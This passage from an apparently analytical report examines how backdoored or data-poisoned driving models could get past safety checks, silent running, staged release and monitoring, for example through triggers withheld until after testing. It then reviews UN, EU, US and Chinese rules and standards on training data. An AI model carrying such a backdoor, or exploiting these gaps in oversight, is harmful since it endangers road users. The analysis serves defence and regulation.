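where $v$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $t$ is the rear car's reaction time, and $b$ and $b_f$ are how hard each can brake. In Wang and colleagues' congestion experiment, the poisoned controller accelerated at 4 metres per second towards a car that was a little over 2 metres ahead and going half as fast. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 3.1 metres. A car with this rule would have braked.

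But the rule would also have triggered braking in many harmless moments, because people in slow traffic drive closer together than it allows. On that circular road, this braking could have brought back the stop-and-go waves that the controller was meant to remove. If a developer relaxes the rule to avoid this, a poisoned planner can bring the car closer to the one ahead before the rule makes it brake.

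At the angled junction, a collision check should prevent the worst cases. If a car on the main road is two seconds away and the self-driving car needs three seconds to clear its path, the check can hold the self-driving car back. The check fails if a parked van hides the other car or the sharp angle puts that car outside the sensors' view.

The check also must not rely on the output of a model that may itself be poisoned. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned detector overlooked cars with a ball on the roof. A check that took its list of nearby vehicles from that detector would approve a path through one of those cars, while one that used radar or unprocessed lidar points might not. A check that relied on a poisoned forecast could let the car pull out in front of a driver who was wrongly predicted to stop.

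Several developers describe safeguards of this kind. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs NVIDIA's end-to-end model alongside a conventional safety system. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that a validation layer in its cars checks the paths its AI model generates. Mobileye has promoted a set of mathematical safe-distance rules since 2017. Elluswamy describes Tesla's driving software as one large network, so it is unclear how much separate code checks its commands. None of these companies appears to have published a test of its safeguards against a poisoned planner.

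### Silent running

A developer can test a new model on real roads without letting it drive, as Tesla does in shadow mode. A person or the current model stays in control of the car.

If 10,000 customers' cars each drive 250 miles a week, silent running tests the new model over 2.5 million miles a week at no risk to anyone. Careful drivers at the angled junction would disagree with a poisoned model, but the developer would have to notice this among a great many harmless disagreements, such as a driver changing lanes a little earlier than the model would.

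The method can't show what happens after the model's first mistake, because the human driver keeps returning the car to an ordinary situation. Errors never compound, and other road users never react to the model's choice. The car also needs enough spare computing power to run a second model.

### Staged release and the mileage it needs

After silent running, the developer can let the new model drive a small group of cars before sending it to the rest. The group has to drive far enough to meet the fault. If a fault occurs on average $\lambda$ times per mile, independently each time, the chance of driving $M$ miles without meeting it is $e^{-\lambda M}$. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once,

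$$1 - e^{-\lambda M} = 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

The first group therefore needs to drive about three times the average distance between faults. The table assumes a fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week, roughly as Waymo's did in 2025:

| Fault occurs once every | Miles needed | 20 cars (1%) | 200 cars (10%) | All 2,000 cars |
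|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 15 weeks | 11 days | 1 day |
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 3 years | 15 weeks | 11 days |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 29 years | 3 years | 15 weeks |

Releasing an update to a small group of cars first is useful only for catching fairly frequent faults. To catch one that occurs once in a million miles, the developer would have to hold the update back from the rest of the fleet for months, leaving those cars without its other improvements.

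Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the developer notices the fault every time a car meets it. If the developer notices only one occurrence in five, the group has to drive five times as far. The group also has to drive where the fault can occur. If all 20 cars work in a city without angled junctions, they will never meet that fault.

An attacker can also make the rate zero by withholding the trigger. If the trigger is a picture that nobody has put up yet, the probability that the trial misses the fault, $e^{-\lambda M}$, is 1 however far the cars drive. Three million trouble-free miles are good evidence that a fault occurs less than once in a million miles only if later miles resemble the trial, and the attacker can change the conditions on any day by putting up the picture.

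Triggers that also occur by chance are much easier to catch. If other vehicles pass the fleet's cars a million times a day in total, they pass the first 20 cars 10,000 times, and about 13 of those passes would match Chen and colleagues' trigger. If someone investigated the sudden swerves, they would probably find the backdoor on the first day.

### Monitoring and rollback

Once a model is in every car, the developer can count near-collisions, hard braking and human interventions, and compare the numbers with those for the previous version. Suppose a fleet normally has two near-collisions a week at angled junctions, but has eight in the week after an update. If the events are independent, chance would produce eight or more in only about one week in 900. But a developer who tracks 1,000 kinds of situation should expect about one such false alarm every week, so staff need to check the recordings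 before acting.

Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version of the model. This can be much faster than repairing the new one, since nobody has to know why it fails. But the earlier version lacks every repair made since, so a developer may have to choose between an unexplained fault in the new model and a known fault in the old one.

UN rules on software updates require rollback to the previous version after a failed update, according to slides from the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021). That requirement would not cover a poisoned model that installs correctly.

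### UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

Most binding vehicle rules protect software, networks and the update process. Few mention training data.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for much of the world, though the United States does not take part in its pre-sale approval system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from development until the last vehicles of a type leave the road. An approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents, tests sample vehicles and certifies the risk management system for up to three years. The manufacturer must report on new attacks at least once a year.

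The regulation has a long list of threats that manufacturers must consider, including staff who abuse their access to servers, a Sybil attack that fakes the presence of many vehicles around a car, and falsified driving data such as mileage or speed. The list does not include training data. The closest listed threat to a poisoned model is probably software that somebody manipulates before an otherwise intact update.

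Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and risks from suppliers. An authority could therefore ask how a carmaker protects its dataset from an insider or an annotation company. It would have a weaker case for asking about bad drivers. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a driver who fails to give way doesn't threaten any component.

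The companion rule on software updates, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), requires manufacturers to be able to identify every software version and to keep data, such as checksums, that reveal changes to it. For each update, they must also record which systems it affects and confirm that it passed verification and validation. This makes it hard to slip altered software into a car, but a model poisoned during training would still have a valid checksum, so catching it depends on what the validation tests cover.

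A UN working document posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, says that safety systems under these rules do not learn continuously on the road. Retraining creates a new version that must be validated again and released through a controlled update. If carmakers adopt federated learning, the combined model would have to go through the same process before it could drive a car.

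### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Other countries, including the United States, can write the parallel version, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own laws.

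Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it could take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This approach could work well for data poisoning, because an authority can ask how a manufacturer knows its training data is sound. But it depends heavily on the authority's expertise, since a manufacturer that never considered poisoning could still present a persuasive case.

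The vehicles will carry a recorder that stores data from around safety-related events, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The data should help investigators establish what a car did. Proposed guidance on reporting cyber incidents, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, concerns threats to the car's electronic control units, so a developer that found poisoned clips in its dataset might conclude that it had nothing to report.

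Many of the cars that supply training data fall outside these rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the rules start at Level 3, where the car drives itself under some conditions and a person takes over on request. Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving and openpilot require the driver to watch the road at all times, so they count as driver assistance.

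The UN forum has also begun work on AI itself. The draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists data poisoning as a risk in managing data and gives examples of how to handle it. An accompanying catalogue links 23 risks, including poisoning, to existing standards. Both documents are non-binding and meant to support manufacturers and authorities. A year earlier, participants submitted proposals for assessing AI datasets used in automated driving. If these ideas enter a later version of Regulation 185, they could close much of the gap.

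### Europe, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem most directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data, which it calls "data poisoning". But the article doesn't apply directly to most motor vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Some details may have changed since an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force, according to a headline on the page of ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

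For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission requires a safety management system and documents showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report on them, and that authorities can retest vehicles already on sale under a broad range of conditions. These tests are harder to anticipate than a fixed procedure, so they are more likely to find a fault that appears only in specific conditions.

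The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can order recalls, and it collects incident reports on both automated driving and driver assistance, which can reveal a fault after it has caused harm. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew the reporting programme with lighter reporting duties. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requested comments on the draft UN rules, which each country still has to incorporate into its own law or formally decline.

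Since January 2026, new vehicle types in China have had to meet national standards for cybersecurity, software updates and driving recorders. China's representative told the UN forum that a national regulation on automated driving would follow the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

Technical standards fill some of the gaps for developers who choose to follow them. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to find and treat cybersecurity risks in a vehicle's electronics. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to this standard. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI safety in road vehicles and covers how developers specify, collect and check their datasets. NIST's guidance describes poisoning and backdoors in the most detail, including the known defences and their limits, but it is voluntary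 and not specific to cars.

| Rule or guidance | Position in December 2026 | Treatment of training data |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Not in its list of threats; "other relevant risk" could include it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it | Covers software versions and updates |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved, not yet in force | Could come up in the safety case |
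| UN working group's AI document | Draft guidance | Names data poisoning |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to vehicles only through future vehicle rules | Names data poisoning |
| US vehicle rules | Self-certification, incident reports and recalls | No specific duty |
| Chinese vehicle standards | Mandatory for new types | Cover cybersecurity, updates and recorders |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Covers vehicle electronics, software and networks |
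| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Covers datasets for vehicle AI |
| NIST's guidance on adversarial machine learning | Voluntary | Names data poisoning and backdoors |
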